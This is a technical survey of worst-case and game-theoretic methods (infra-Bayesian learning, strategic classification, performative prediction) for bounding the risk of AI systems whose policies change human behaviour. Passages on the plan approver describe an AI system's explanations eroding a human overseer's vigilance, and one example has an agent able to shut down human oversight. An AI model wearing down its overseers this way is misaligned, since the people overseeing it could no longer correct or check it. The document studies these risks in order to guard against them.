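A worst-case planner can make a good plan and then abandon it when new evidence arrives. Suppose a delivery robot is at a door where someone may wave. Its credal set has two corners, A and B. Under A, the person waves with probability 0.5, and a wave means "come in". Under B, the person waves with probability 0.01, and a wave means "stay away". After a wave, entering is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, while waiting is worth 0.4 under both. If nobody waves, the robot gets 0.5 whatever it planned.

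| Plan if someone waves | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0.750 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Wait | 0.450 | 0.499 | 0.450 |

The robot therefore plans to enter if someone waves. Suppose someone does wave, and the robot updates A and B separately by Bayes' rule. Entering now has a worst case of 0 and waiting has a worst case of 0.4, so the robot waits. It has dropped its plan because of an event the plan already covered. Updating this way discards the fact that a wave was very unlikely under B.

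Appel and Kosoy keep two more numbers, λ and b, with each distribution μ. The value of a quantity f becomes λ · E[f] + b, where E[f] is its expected value under μ, λ is the probability μ gave to what the agent has seen, and b is what the possibilities since ruled out contributed to the expected value. After the wave, λ is 0.5 and b is 0.25 for A, while λ is 0.01 and b is 0.495 for B. The worst cases are then the same as before the wave, and the robot enters as planned. A set of distributions with these added numbers is called an infradistribution. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

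### People who predict the policy

Some people react to what they expect the system to do, like the pedestrian who counts on the car to stop. Gelb describes how a good predictor, Omega, can exploit an ordinary Bayesian, Bob. Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer, and offers Bob a bet that pays $1.10 if he answers correctly and costs him $1 if he doesn't. Bob expects to gain 5 cents on the bet. But Omega can foresee Bob's answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

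Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the example, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Betting has a negative worst case, so she refuses. Bob could also protect himself, but only by believing that the right answer depends on what he says. Ingrid's caution is useful against gaming in general. For example, a fraudster who studies an automated lender may submit only the kind of application that the lender misjudges.

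Newcomb's problem is a harder case. An agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Kosoy lets the adversary choose the prediction freely but assigns infinite reward to any outcome in which the prediction turns out false, so a false prediction can never be the worst case. The worst case is then a correct prediction, which yields $1 million if the agent's policy is to take one box and $1,000 if its policy is to take both, so the agent takes one box. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel replace the infinite reward with an empty credal set, which expresses that a false prediction is impossible.

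The method fails when nothing tests the prediction. Suppose the closed box is transparent, and the predictor leaves it empty because it wrongly believes that the agent would take both boxes if the closed box were full. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the predictor wrong. The theory excludes such cases by requiring pseudocausality, the condition that outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. People can break this condition too. A pedestrian who wrongly believes that the car won't stop may never step out, and so never learn that it would.

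In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched to taking one box at that point. However, they had told it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the test shows that the agent can plan around a known predictor but not that it can learn how people predict it. A designer who treats each whole policy as one action doesn't need infra-Bayesian planning for this, since h\* already covers how people respond to the policy.

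### What the learner can guarantee

Kosoy proved in 2024 that a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a broad class of problems where linear equations define the credal sets. The average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear.

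They also proved a bound for episodes with several steps, in which people's responses can depend on a state. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is of order H√(S³AT), again apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power of T. Even so, the new bound on average regret becomes small only after a great many episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, it is about 0.7 per episode after a million episodes, when the guaranteed value of an episode is at most 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 50 million episodes. The learner may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

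Neither result came with a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak gave one in October 2026 for the case in which actions and outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and the average outcome satisfies unknown linear equations. Their learner keeps a region of pairs of action and average outcome that it treats as possible, and plays the action whose worst outcome in that region is best. When results fall outside the region, the learner enlarges it to include them. The number of enlargements needed grows only with the logarithm of T. A version that checks the results only at fixed intervals has regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the version that checks after every outcome, which lowers the regret to order √T, the best order any learner can achieve in the worst case.

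Slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Kosoy and Pathak prove this when the outcomes form a simplex (the natural shape if people choose from a finite list of behaviours), when the actions form a general polytope, and when the equations are a little more complicated. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when h\* is known. They also give a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

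These hardness results matter less if the system has only a few policies to choose from. An older algorithm called Exp3 runs quickly in that case and achieves regret of order √T without credal sets. A car company comparing five driving styles could use it. Robust bandits are useful when there are too many actions to try each one, which is also when the computational limits apply.

### Experiments with a trap

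Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one test, the reward probability was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which had the higher guaranteed minimum. Each Bayesian agent used for comparison was certain that the two probabilities were at one particular combination of their upper or lower limits, and some of these agents chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this result isn't strong evidence against Bayesian methods.

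Their trap experiment is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has some chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

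| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. A Bayesian with a badly wrong prior caused a catastrophe in about two thirds of runs. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a lot of reward by being cautious. Its median regret was 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, since the better arm gives 0.4 more reward per pull.

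The problems had no states and very few hypotheses, and according to the paper, the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. No people took part, and nothing in the trap experiment reacted to the agent. The results support worst-case planning when a designer has no reliable prior, but they provide little evidence about how well it handles human reactions.

### When people leave the set

h\*(x) can differ between actions, but h\* itself stays fixed throughout the game. In the office example, if months of persuasive explanations bring the approver's catch rate below the lowest rate h\* allows, the theorems no longer apply. A hypothesis with a wider range restores the guarantee, but the guaranteed worst-case value then doesn't reflect how careful the approver is at the start.

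A better model treats the approver's level of care as a state that can change. Suppose the approver is either careful and catches at least 90 per cent of unsafe plans, or trusting and catches at least 60 per cent. After each plan, a careful approver becomes trusting with a probability between 0 and 0.02. In the worst case, the chance that the approver is still careful after 100 plans is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The upper bound on the probability that the next plan is unsafe and gets approved has then risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 3.6 in 1,000. A system that plans with this model can take into account that its explanations weaken the check, and choose differently.

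The theory can represent such states. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts by Gelb, covers decision processes in which each transition has its own credal set, and methods for finding good policies when those sets are known. Learning the sets is harder, because Appel and Kosoy's theorem for episodes assumes that every episode starts from the same state, while an approver who has become too trusting stays that way the next day. A designer could define an episode as a year, but the learner would then get very few episodes. The approver's trust is also hard to observe, and someone has to think of including it in the model.

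### Traps and the difference between regret and harm

A trap is a mistake that the agent can't undo. Suppose one of two buttons permanently shuts down human oversight, the agent must press one to get any reward, and it has no evidence about which is which. Whatever it does, there is some hypothesis under which it falls into the trap with probability at least one half. No learning algorithm can guarantee low regret here, so theorems about learning have to assume that there are no traps, or something close to it. The bandit game satisfies this assumption because the same actions and credal sets are available in every round, whatever happened before.

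People's reactions can be traps because they may be irreversible. A company that loses its customers' trust may not win it back, and an approver whom the system persuades to switch off the approval step can no longer correct the system. Even in the trap experiment, where the game continued after a catastrophe, the cautious agent caused a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs, because both arms looked the same at the start and it had to pull one to learn anything.

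Low regret is also compatible with a lot of harm. Suppose the reward is 0 if a round causes harm and 1 if it doesn't, and a learner's regret over T rounds is at most √T. Over a million rounds, the learner may cause up to 1,000 more harmful events than the best guaranteed action would allow. The limit of 1 in 10,000 at the crossing would permit only 100 in total. Much of the excess may come early, while the learner is still finding out how people respond. The lower bound that Kosoy and Pathak cite means that a cleverer algorithm can't fix this in general. If the reward also includes benefits such as speed, faster journeys can offset harm and keep regret low.

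The learner also doesn't end up with a set that a verifier could use. Kosoy and Pathak's learner starts with a narrow region and widens it only after unexpected outcomes. If people never use part of the freedom that h\* gives them, the learner never discovers that part, and it doesn't need to, because its rewards have been good enough. But the undiscovered part matters most for a safety proof. Pedestrians who have been careful for a year may still become careless in a way that h\* always allowed, and the learned region won't include that behavior.

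### Whether worst-case planning is too pessimistic

Infra-Bayesian agents face the usual objection to worst-case rules, that they are too cautious. Almost any action could end badly if people responded in the worst imaginable way, and anyone might have a stroke in the next minute, so an agent that planned around such possibilities would be unable to act.

Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and that it has many hypotheses, some more precise than others. A vague hypothesis may allow patients to respond to conversations at any rate from 0.3 to 0.9, while a more precise one allows only 0.7 to 0.9. If patients stay in the narrower range, both hypotheses are true, and a learner with low regret for both must eventually average about 0.7 or more. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner will always do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis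 guarantees. Disasters that are equally bad whatever the agent does, like the stroke, do not affect its choices because they lower the value of every action by the same amount.

This answers the charge of paralysis, but it makes the learner somewhat less safe. A learner that takes the precise hypothesis seriously has to try conversations. If patients actually respond at 0.3, they will have taken about 15 doses after 50 days. The learner expected at least 35 under the precise hypothesis, so it rejects that hypothesis and switches to texts. By then, patients have taken about 10 fewer doses than if it had sent texts from the start. That may be acceptable for a mild medicine, but not if each failure is a death.

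A designer can prevent such trials by leaving the precise hypotheses out of H. Aryal and colleagues' agent in the test with two ranges works this way, and it would never switch to the other arm, however often that arm gave a higher reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make an arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. But this brings back the pessimism that the many hypotheses were meant to remove. Adding precise hypotheses is safe only to the extent that the system can tolerate the losses from finding out that they are wrong.

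## Game theory and people who respond to incentives

An infra-Bayesian learner finds out how people respond by trying things on them, and some of those trials do harm. Designers who know what people want may be able to predict those responses beforehand. For example, a pedestrian who wants to save time and expects to be safe steps out in front of a car that always yields. She acts differently around different cars while still wanting to cross quickly and unhurt. A model built on that wish can predict how she will treat a car that nobody has deployed yet, which past data on her behaviour can't do.

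Economists drew this lesson from the Lucas critique and began a programme called microfoundations, which derives a population's behaviour from the aims of the individuals in it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes the hope that such models would predict how people respond to a policy. In this report's notation, designers would calculate D(π) from people's aims instead of waiting to observe it. The paper shows that, in its own model, a designer can find the best decision rule from information about individuals, without deploying any rule.

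### Followers and opponents

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and then does whatever best serves their own aims. A developer who deploys a policy π moves first. If u(b, π) is what a person gets from behaviour b under that policy, the model predicts that the person will choose the b that maximises u(b, π), and the developer chooses π anticipating that response.

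In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so people playing one against an AI system want it to fail. The imaginary opponent in worst-case verification plays this way. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) describes an early zero-sum model in which people try to mislead a learning system and don't care which label they get. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, object that some outcomes are good for both sides, such as when a good college admits a good student.

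At the crossing, a zero-sum model assumes that someone steps out every time the car passes. The risk is then at least 0.002, or 20 in 10,000, and higher if people time the step to give the car less room. The zero-sum bound is valid whatever people want, provided the model includes everything they could do. A Stackelberg bound can be much lower because it takes into account that pedestrians don't want to be hit, but its reliability depends on how well the designers know people's aims.

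### The standard model of strategic classification

The best-known Stackelberg model of gaming, by Hardt and colleagues, uses the trade-off already described between the benefit of gaming and its cost. The designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people, and both sides know the costs. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

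Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 60 are qualified, passing is worth 10 units of effort, and each point of score takes 1 unit to fake. Nobody gains by faking more than 10 points, so a threshold of 60 lets in people with true scores down to 50. The designer therefore raises the threshold to 70. Qualified applicants can still reach it by faking at most 10 points, but everyone else would need to fake more than is worthwhile.

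This works only if the designer has correctly estimated the cost of faking a point. If a point costs half a unit, people can fake 20 points, and applicants with true scores as low as 50 pass again.

| Threshold | Cost per point | Lowest true score that passes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 50 | Accepts unqualified people from 50 to 60 |
| 70 | 1 | 60 | None |
| 70 | 0.5 | 50 | Accepts unqualified people from 50 to 60 |
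| 80 | 0.5 | 60 | None |
| 80 | 1 | 70 | Rejects qualified people from 60 to 70 |

Even when the rule makes no mistakes, it burdens honest people. At a threshold of 70, a qualified applicant with a true score of 65 must fake 5 points or fail. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. If qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them must fake an average of 5 points, so the burden is 1.25 units per qualified applicant. Raising the threshold to 80 increases the burden to 5 units.

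Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming also places a higher burden on applicants. The Stackelberg solution is the most accurate, and among the thresholds worth considering it burdens applicants the most. They also found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and they recommended thresholds between the two extremes. For a safety guarantee, such a threshold would let some unqualified people through.

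A designer may do better by raising the cost of faking. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lets the designer pay to change that cost. If checks on applicants raised it to 2 units per point, a threshold of 65 would be enough, and the burden would fall from 1.25 to about 0.6.

### Sets of possible payoffs

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that they knew was only roughly right. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that, however small the error in the assumed cost, there is some population for which a rule that is perfect under that cost may do no better than chance under the true one. The two results don't conflict, because the theorem is about the worst possible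 population and the experiment is about one real dataset. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing much about the population has to account for that worst case.

Assuming that faking is easier than it probably is doesn't solve this. In the table, a designer who sets the threshold at 80 as a precaution rejects qualified people if the true cost of faking is 1. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make the same point, noting that gaming sometimes helps the designer because a qualified person can use it to correct a wrong rejection. But their measure counts both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If a safety specification counts only accepting unqualified people as harm, the precaution works, but it still rejects qualified people.

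Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the single cost with a convex set of plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result over the set is best. Each cost in the set implies one distribution of responses to a given rule π. These distributions and their averages form a policy-indexed credal set C(π). Designers can build C(π) without having seen anyone react to π, which is the best argument for game theory as a source of bounds. The bound also holds if people's costs change over time, as long as they stay in the set of plausible costs.

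Checking such a bound can be easy. For a given linear rule (one that adds up weighted features), Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm finds the worst cost in the set in time that grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. Finding the best rule is harder. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for costs that split into one part for the starting point and another for the end point, as with the price of books, but proved that for general costs even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard.

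The costs may depend on the policy. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell and families spent more on essay coaching. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh let this year's admission rule determine the set of costs that next year's applicants may face. They simulated admissions with applicants drawn from real distributions of test scores and activities. The table compares their rule with one that ignores the effect on later costs.

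| Per 100 applicants | Rule that anticipates later costs | Rule that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified people who gamed, first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Unqualified people who gamed, second year | 2.3 | 16.5 |

The forward-looking rule made gaming much harder in the second year, but many more qualified applicants had to game in the first. Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers that set how the rule affects the later difficulty of gaming, and they supplied those numbers to their method. The simulation therefore supports using this link when designers know it, but gives little evidence that they could find it.

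### People who respond only approximately well

People who calculated perfectly would fake just enough to reach the threshold, so scores would pile up there and nobody who could gain by faking would remain just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores from 2003 show no such gap, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620. Restaurant ratings on Yelp also show no clear jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star.

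Quantal response is a standard model of imperfect choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of behaviour b is proportional to exp(λ · u(b, π)), where λ measures how precisely people choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the best response. Suppose λ = 0.2 and an applicant with a true score of 55 either fakes up to the threshold or does nothing. At a threshold of 60, faking brings a net gain of 5 units, and she fakes with probability 0.73. At 70 it brings a net loss of 5 units, but she still fakes with probability 0.27. The designer can limit the expected number of unqualified people who pass, but can't promise that there will be none. If λ is uncertain, a range of values for λ gives another policy-indexed set.

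Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a related model in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule, so that some people overshoot the threshold and others fall short. They also consider a much weaker assumption, that nobody spends more on gaming than the prize is worth. In the example, this makes the threshold of 70 safe, because no one fakes more than 10 points however badly they calculate. Perfect calculators are therefore the worst case. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove something similar for a broad class of responses, showing that a designer who assumes perfect calculation sets the highest threshold. They count this against the standard model because a higher threshold burdens applicants. The higher threshold is an advantage if the aim is a bound that holds, though the quantal applicant who spends 15 units on a prize worth 10 would still break the bound.

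Psychological biases can make people game a system more or less than a rational model predicts. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) distinguish over-defence, where the designer guards against gaming that never happens, from under-defence, where people game more than the model predicts. If applicants feel the burden of faking twice as strongly as they should, they fake at most 5 points, and a threshold of 70 shuts out qualified people who score between 60 and 65. Applicants who overrate a small chance of success may fake too much. Only under-defence breaks a limit on unqualified acceptances.

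People may also misunderstand the rule. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh found that participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. They show that such mistakes can leave a designer worse off than if people gamed the rule perfectly, because qualified people may aim at the wrong feature and fail. Keeping the rule secret adds to the confusion. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who respond to a guess at the rule, and warns that a designer who assumes they know the real rule can go wrong even if the guess is close.

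Some people have several equally good responses. Hardt and colleagues assume that someone who is indifferent between faking and doing nothing will do nothing, which favors the designer. A cautious designer takes the worst case over all the best responses. An even safer approach includes every response whose payoff is within some margin of the best, because a tiny error in the payoffs can make a second-best choice the best one. With a margin of 2 units, an applicant might spend 12 units to win 10, and the threshold would have to be 72.

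### Learning policies without a full model of people's aims

Recent work tries to keep the structure of these games while assuming less about people. In *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, Chen, Chen and Li (2024) don't specify a utility function. They assume that people can change only a few features, each with a few possible values. An applicant to a graduate school, for example, can improve her language score but can't change her age or previous school. She looks only at how the policy would treat her under each option open to her, rather than at the whole policy. The designer trains a model to predict her choice from that short list and uses the model to improve the policy over repeated rounds.

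This requires less data because the model learns from every applicant, not just from the average result of each deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges if the true pattern of responses belongs to a certain class of smooth functions. Perfect best responses often jump, which puts them outside that class, but the method still did well on them in simulations. The method also needs new people from the same population in every round.

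Other researchers have extended the standard model to more complicated rules. People's best responses to non-linear classifiers usually have no formula, so Geary (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, approximates them and uses the approximation in training. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows a limit of such extensions by constructing a class of rules that a designer could learn from data if people didn't respond to them, but can't learn once they do, even with very simple costs. The paper then looks for positive results in problems with geometric structure.

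### When the actual reaction is the worst case

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* that, under some conditions, planning for people's actual reaction is the same problem as planning for a limited opponent. Their rule scores each person by a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. People in the unfavoured class, such as those who would rightly be refused a loan, respond by shifting their features by Πθ, where the matrix Π describes how strongly the features respond to the weights.

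With a single feature, Π is a positive number γ and the shift is γθ. Suppose instead that an opponent may move each unfavoured person by any amount from −γ|θ| to γ|θ|. The opponent does the most damage by raising their scores as far as possible, with a shift of exactly γθ, so the two problems give the same average loss. The second problem is a form of adversarially robust classification, which trains a classifier to withstand the worst change to each input within some limit. Here the limit grows with the weights, so the set of possible changes depends on the policy.

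The theorem allows a reaction of any strength, provided it makes classification harder. It also assumes a linear rule, a shift that is linear in the weights, a favoured class that doesn't move, and fixed shares of the two classes. Everyone in the unfavoured class moves by the same amount, whereas in the standard model people far below the threshold don't move. The designer must also know Π. Cyffers and colleagues estimate it from successive deployments, a method that worked well in their experiments but has no proof of convergence. If the estimate of γ is too low, the real shift lies outside the opponent's limits, and the bound fails in the same way as a fixed one.

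### The crossing and the approver

Game theory handles the crossing example well. Suppose being hit is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 1,000 units, and she loses w units by waiting, more if she is late. If stepping out gets her hit with probability r, she steps out when w is greater than 1,000r. Say r is 0.02 for human drivers. Then only people who would lose more than 20 units by waiting step out, and 5 per cent of passes involve such a person. For the car that always yields, r is 0.002, so the cut-off drops to 2 units. If 40 per cent of passes involve someone who would lose more than 2 units, the model predicts the rise to 0.40 that the fixed bound missed.

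Designers could have estimated these figures before deployment by finding out how much people dislike waiting. They could also allow for uncertainty about the harm of being hit. If it is as bad as losing between 500 and 1,000 units, the cut-off is between 1 and 2 units. If 45 per cent of passes involve someone who would lose more than 1 unit by waiting, the designers can guarantee a risk of at most 9 in 10,000, compared with at least 20 in 10,000 for the zero-sum model. However, an estimate based on dislike of waiting would leave out a teenager who steps out because he enjoys making cars stop.

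Game theory also fits the approver's case at first. Suppose reading a plan carefully takes her 0.3 units of effort, and catching an unsafe plan is worth 50 units to her. If she believes that 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, careful reading is worth about 0.5 units per plan, so she does it. If she comes to believe that only 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, it is worth 0.05 units and she skims. Under this model, one remedy is to mix in faulty test plans until at least 6 plans in 1,000 contain something she gains by catching.

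But the calculation treats her beliefs and wants as fixed, and persuasion changes both. The system's explanations may have convinced her that unsafe plans are rare. They may also convince her that delays matter more than errors, which would make catching an unsafe plan worth less to her. A set of possible payoffs covers this only if it accounts for every belief and want the system could produce in her, and those depend on the policy. To fill in the set, designers would need a theory of persuasion, which the game doesn't include.

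Game theorists can reply that a rational approver is hard to mislead. If she knows how the system chooses its explanations, her estimates after hearing them must average to her estimate beforehand. Suppose she starts at 1 per cent, and 95 per cent of explanations lower her estimate to 0.1 per cent. The other 5 per cent must then raise it to about 18 per cent, and she would read the plans that came with those explanations very carefully. This limits persuasion only if she knows the system's policy and updates her beliefs perfectly. An approver faced with a new kind of argument does neither, and no similar rule limits changes in what she wants.

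### Unknown payoffs, many equilibria and slow learning

Designers who can't name a plausible set of payoffs could try to learn people's responses by deploying one rule after another. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who knows neither people's true features nor their costs. It measures regret against the best fixed rule, taking into account how people would have responded to that rule. A designer with low regret can still cause harm while learning, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that in some settings a single bad round is unacceptable.

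People also respond to one another. A pedestrian may hesitate to step out alone but follow a crowd, so everyone waiting and everyone going can both be equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) model people whose gaming affects others. They prove that, under certain assumptions, there is only one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and a computer can find it efficiently. If those assumptions fail, designers can take the worst case over all equilibria, as they would over several best responses, and accept a wider set.

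Equilibrium is the wrong concept when people act together, because a group may gain from a change that none of its members would make alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to influence the app's prices. Designers can treat such a group as a single player with its own aims. If the residents of a street want to force automated cars off it, the group is close to a zero-sum opponent, and the bound at the crossing rises towards 20 in 10,000 or more.

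Best responses describe how people behave once they have adapted, not while they are still learning. If each person follows either the old habit or the best response, overall behaviour at every stage is a mixture of the two, so a convex set that contains both covers the whole change. Such a set would not cover people who experiment along the way, for example by testing how late they can step out before the car fails to stop.

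People who look ahead may not give their best response even after they have learned the rule. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers applicants who return in later rounds and care about future results. Such an applicant might avoid gaming the rule this year so that the designer sets a lower threshold next year. To predict her, the designer needs a model of how she expects the designer to learn, which raises the grain of truth problem again.

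## Recalculating the bound each time the system changes

Designers can change the AI system's policy in small steps, measure how people behave after each step and recalculate the bound before the next. They need a limit on how far one step can shift people's behaviour, but they don't need to know why it shifts. This method is an option for designers who don't trust game theory to predict reactions from people's aims, or who doubt that the class of hypotheses used in infra-Bayesian learning contains a true one.

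Suppose ten small changes separate ordinary human driving from the car that always yields, and each raises the probability that someone steps out by at most 0.04. The probability starts at 0.05. Designers who make all ten changes at once have to allow for a probability of 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45. Suppose they instead make one change at a time and measure the probability after each. If people react half as strongly as the limit allows, the probability after nine changes is 0.23, so the bound for the last change is 0.23 + 0.04 = 0.27. If the probability of a collision when someone steps out is 0.002, the upper bound on the overall collision probability falls from 9 in 10,000 to 5.4 in 10,000. This improvement comes entirely from the measurements, since the limit of 0.04 per change is the same in both cases.

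### Stable and optimal policies

Designers who re-plan each time they get new data hope the process will settle on one policy. In the 2020 paper that founded performative prediction, Perdomo and three colleagues defined two kinds of solution. Let Loss(π, P) be the average loss of policy π when people behave according to P, and let D(π) again be the behaviour that π brings about. A policy is performatively optimal if it minimises Loss(π, D(π)), the loss after people have reacted to it. A policy π_S is performatively stable if no other policy has a lower loss on D(π_S). Designers who look only at current data have no reason to change a stable policy, although another policy might do better once people reacted to it.

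The stable and optimal predictions differ for the sign at the crossing. When it displays ŷ, the share of passes at which someone steps out is 0.40 − 0.6ŷ. Designers who start at 0.40 and always display the last observed share will show 0.16, then 0.30, 0.22 and 0.27, and eventually settle at the stable prediction, 0.25. But if the loss is the average squared error, the optimal prediction is about 0.32. It is too high, since someone then steps out at only 21 per cent of passes, yet its loss is 0.177, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction. The loss is lower because the exaggerated number makes people more careful, and a rarer event is easier to predict. Misinforming people in this way also makes the crossing safer.

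Retraining converges if people react weakly enough. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the condition from the 2020 paper as εβ/γ < 1. Here ε is the sensitivity of D (written L earlier), β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable policy by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.6 for the sign. If people reacted twice as strongly, so that the share was 0.55 − 1.2ŷ, then 0.25 would still be stable, but retraining wouldn't converge to it. Starting from 0.30, the sign would show 0.19, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.35, moving further from 0.25 each time.

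A stable policy can still be dangerous, because its risk may be far above the permitted level.

### Ambiguity sets that move with the policy

The latest data are also only a sample, so Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, put an ambiguity set around the distribution observed under each policy and judge the policy by its worst case in that set. The centre of the set depends on the policy, so if the set is closed and convex, it is a policy-indexed credal set. Their definitions of robust stability and robust optimality replace the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss. In each round, designers find the policy with the lowest worst-case loss over the previous policy's set, deploy it and collect new data.

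Planning for the worst case can help retraining converge. Jia and colleagues show that, for some losses, it is the same as adding a penalty for large weights in the decision rule. The convergence factor becomes εβ/(γ + ρ), where ρ measures the curvature that the penalty adds. With ε = 1.2 and β = γ = 1, ordinary retraining has a factor of 1.2 and may not converge. A penalty with ρ = 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.8. The penalty makes the rule change less from round to round, which gives people less to react to.

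Jia and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated borrowers, who changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look less likely to default. They trained each model on 200 cases and tested it on about 3,600, in 50 trials. When borrowers reacted weakly, the robust method did about as well as ordinary retraining. It did consistently better when borrowers reacted strongly, but diverged when their reaction was too strong.

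In that method the set moves with the policy but keeps its size. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the size depend on the policy too, so designers can use a wider set for policies whose effects they know less well. They set the size indirectly, by penalising distributions for their distance from the data with a weight that varies with the policy. They prove that the process converges to a stable point under a similar limit on the reaction, and that it ends up near that point if the worst case is found only approximately. In their credit simulation, the process settled within 20 rounds at every reaction strength they plotted. After borrowers had reacted, the robust classifier was more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, which did better only when borrowers didn't react at all.

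Both papers also give an upper limit on how much worse the stable policy can be than the optimal one. This limit grows with the square of ε, so it quadruples when the strength of the reaction doubles. Wang and colleagues say the gap arises because retraining adjusts to the last reaction without accounting for the next one.

That short-sightedness matters more for a safety guarantee than for average accuracy. The ambiguity set is built around people's reaction to the *previous* policy, so designers have no valid bound for any policy they deploy until the policy stops changing.

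### A safety radius that allows for the next reaction

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, which Omid Mirzaeedodangeh and three colleagues first released in November 2025, aims to provide a valid bound at every update. It builds on conformal prediction, which measures the errors in past forecasts and sets a margin that covers nearly all of them. With 99 past errors, for example, the margin could be the 90th smallest. If the next case comes from the same distribution as those 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the margin.

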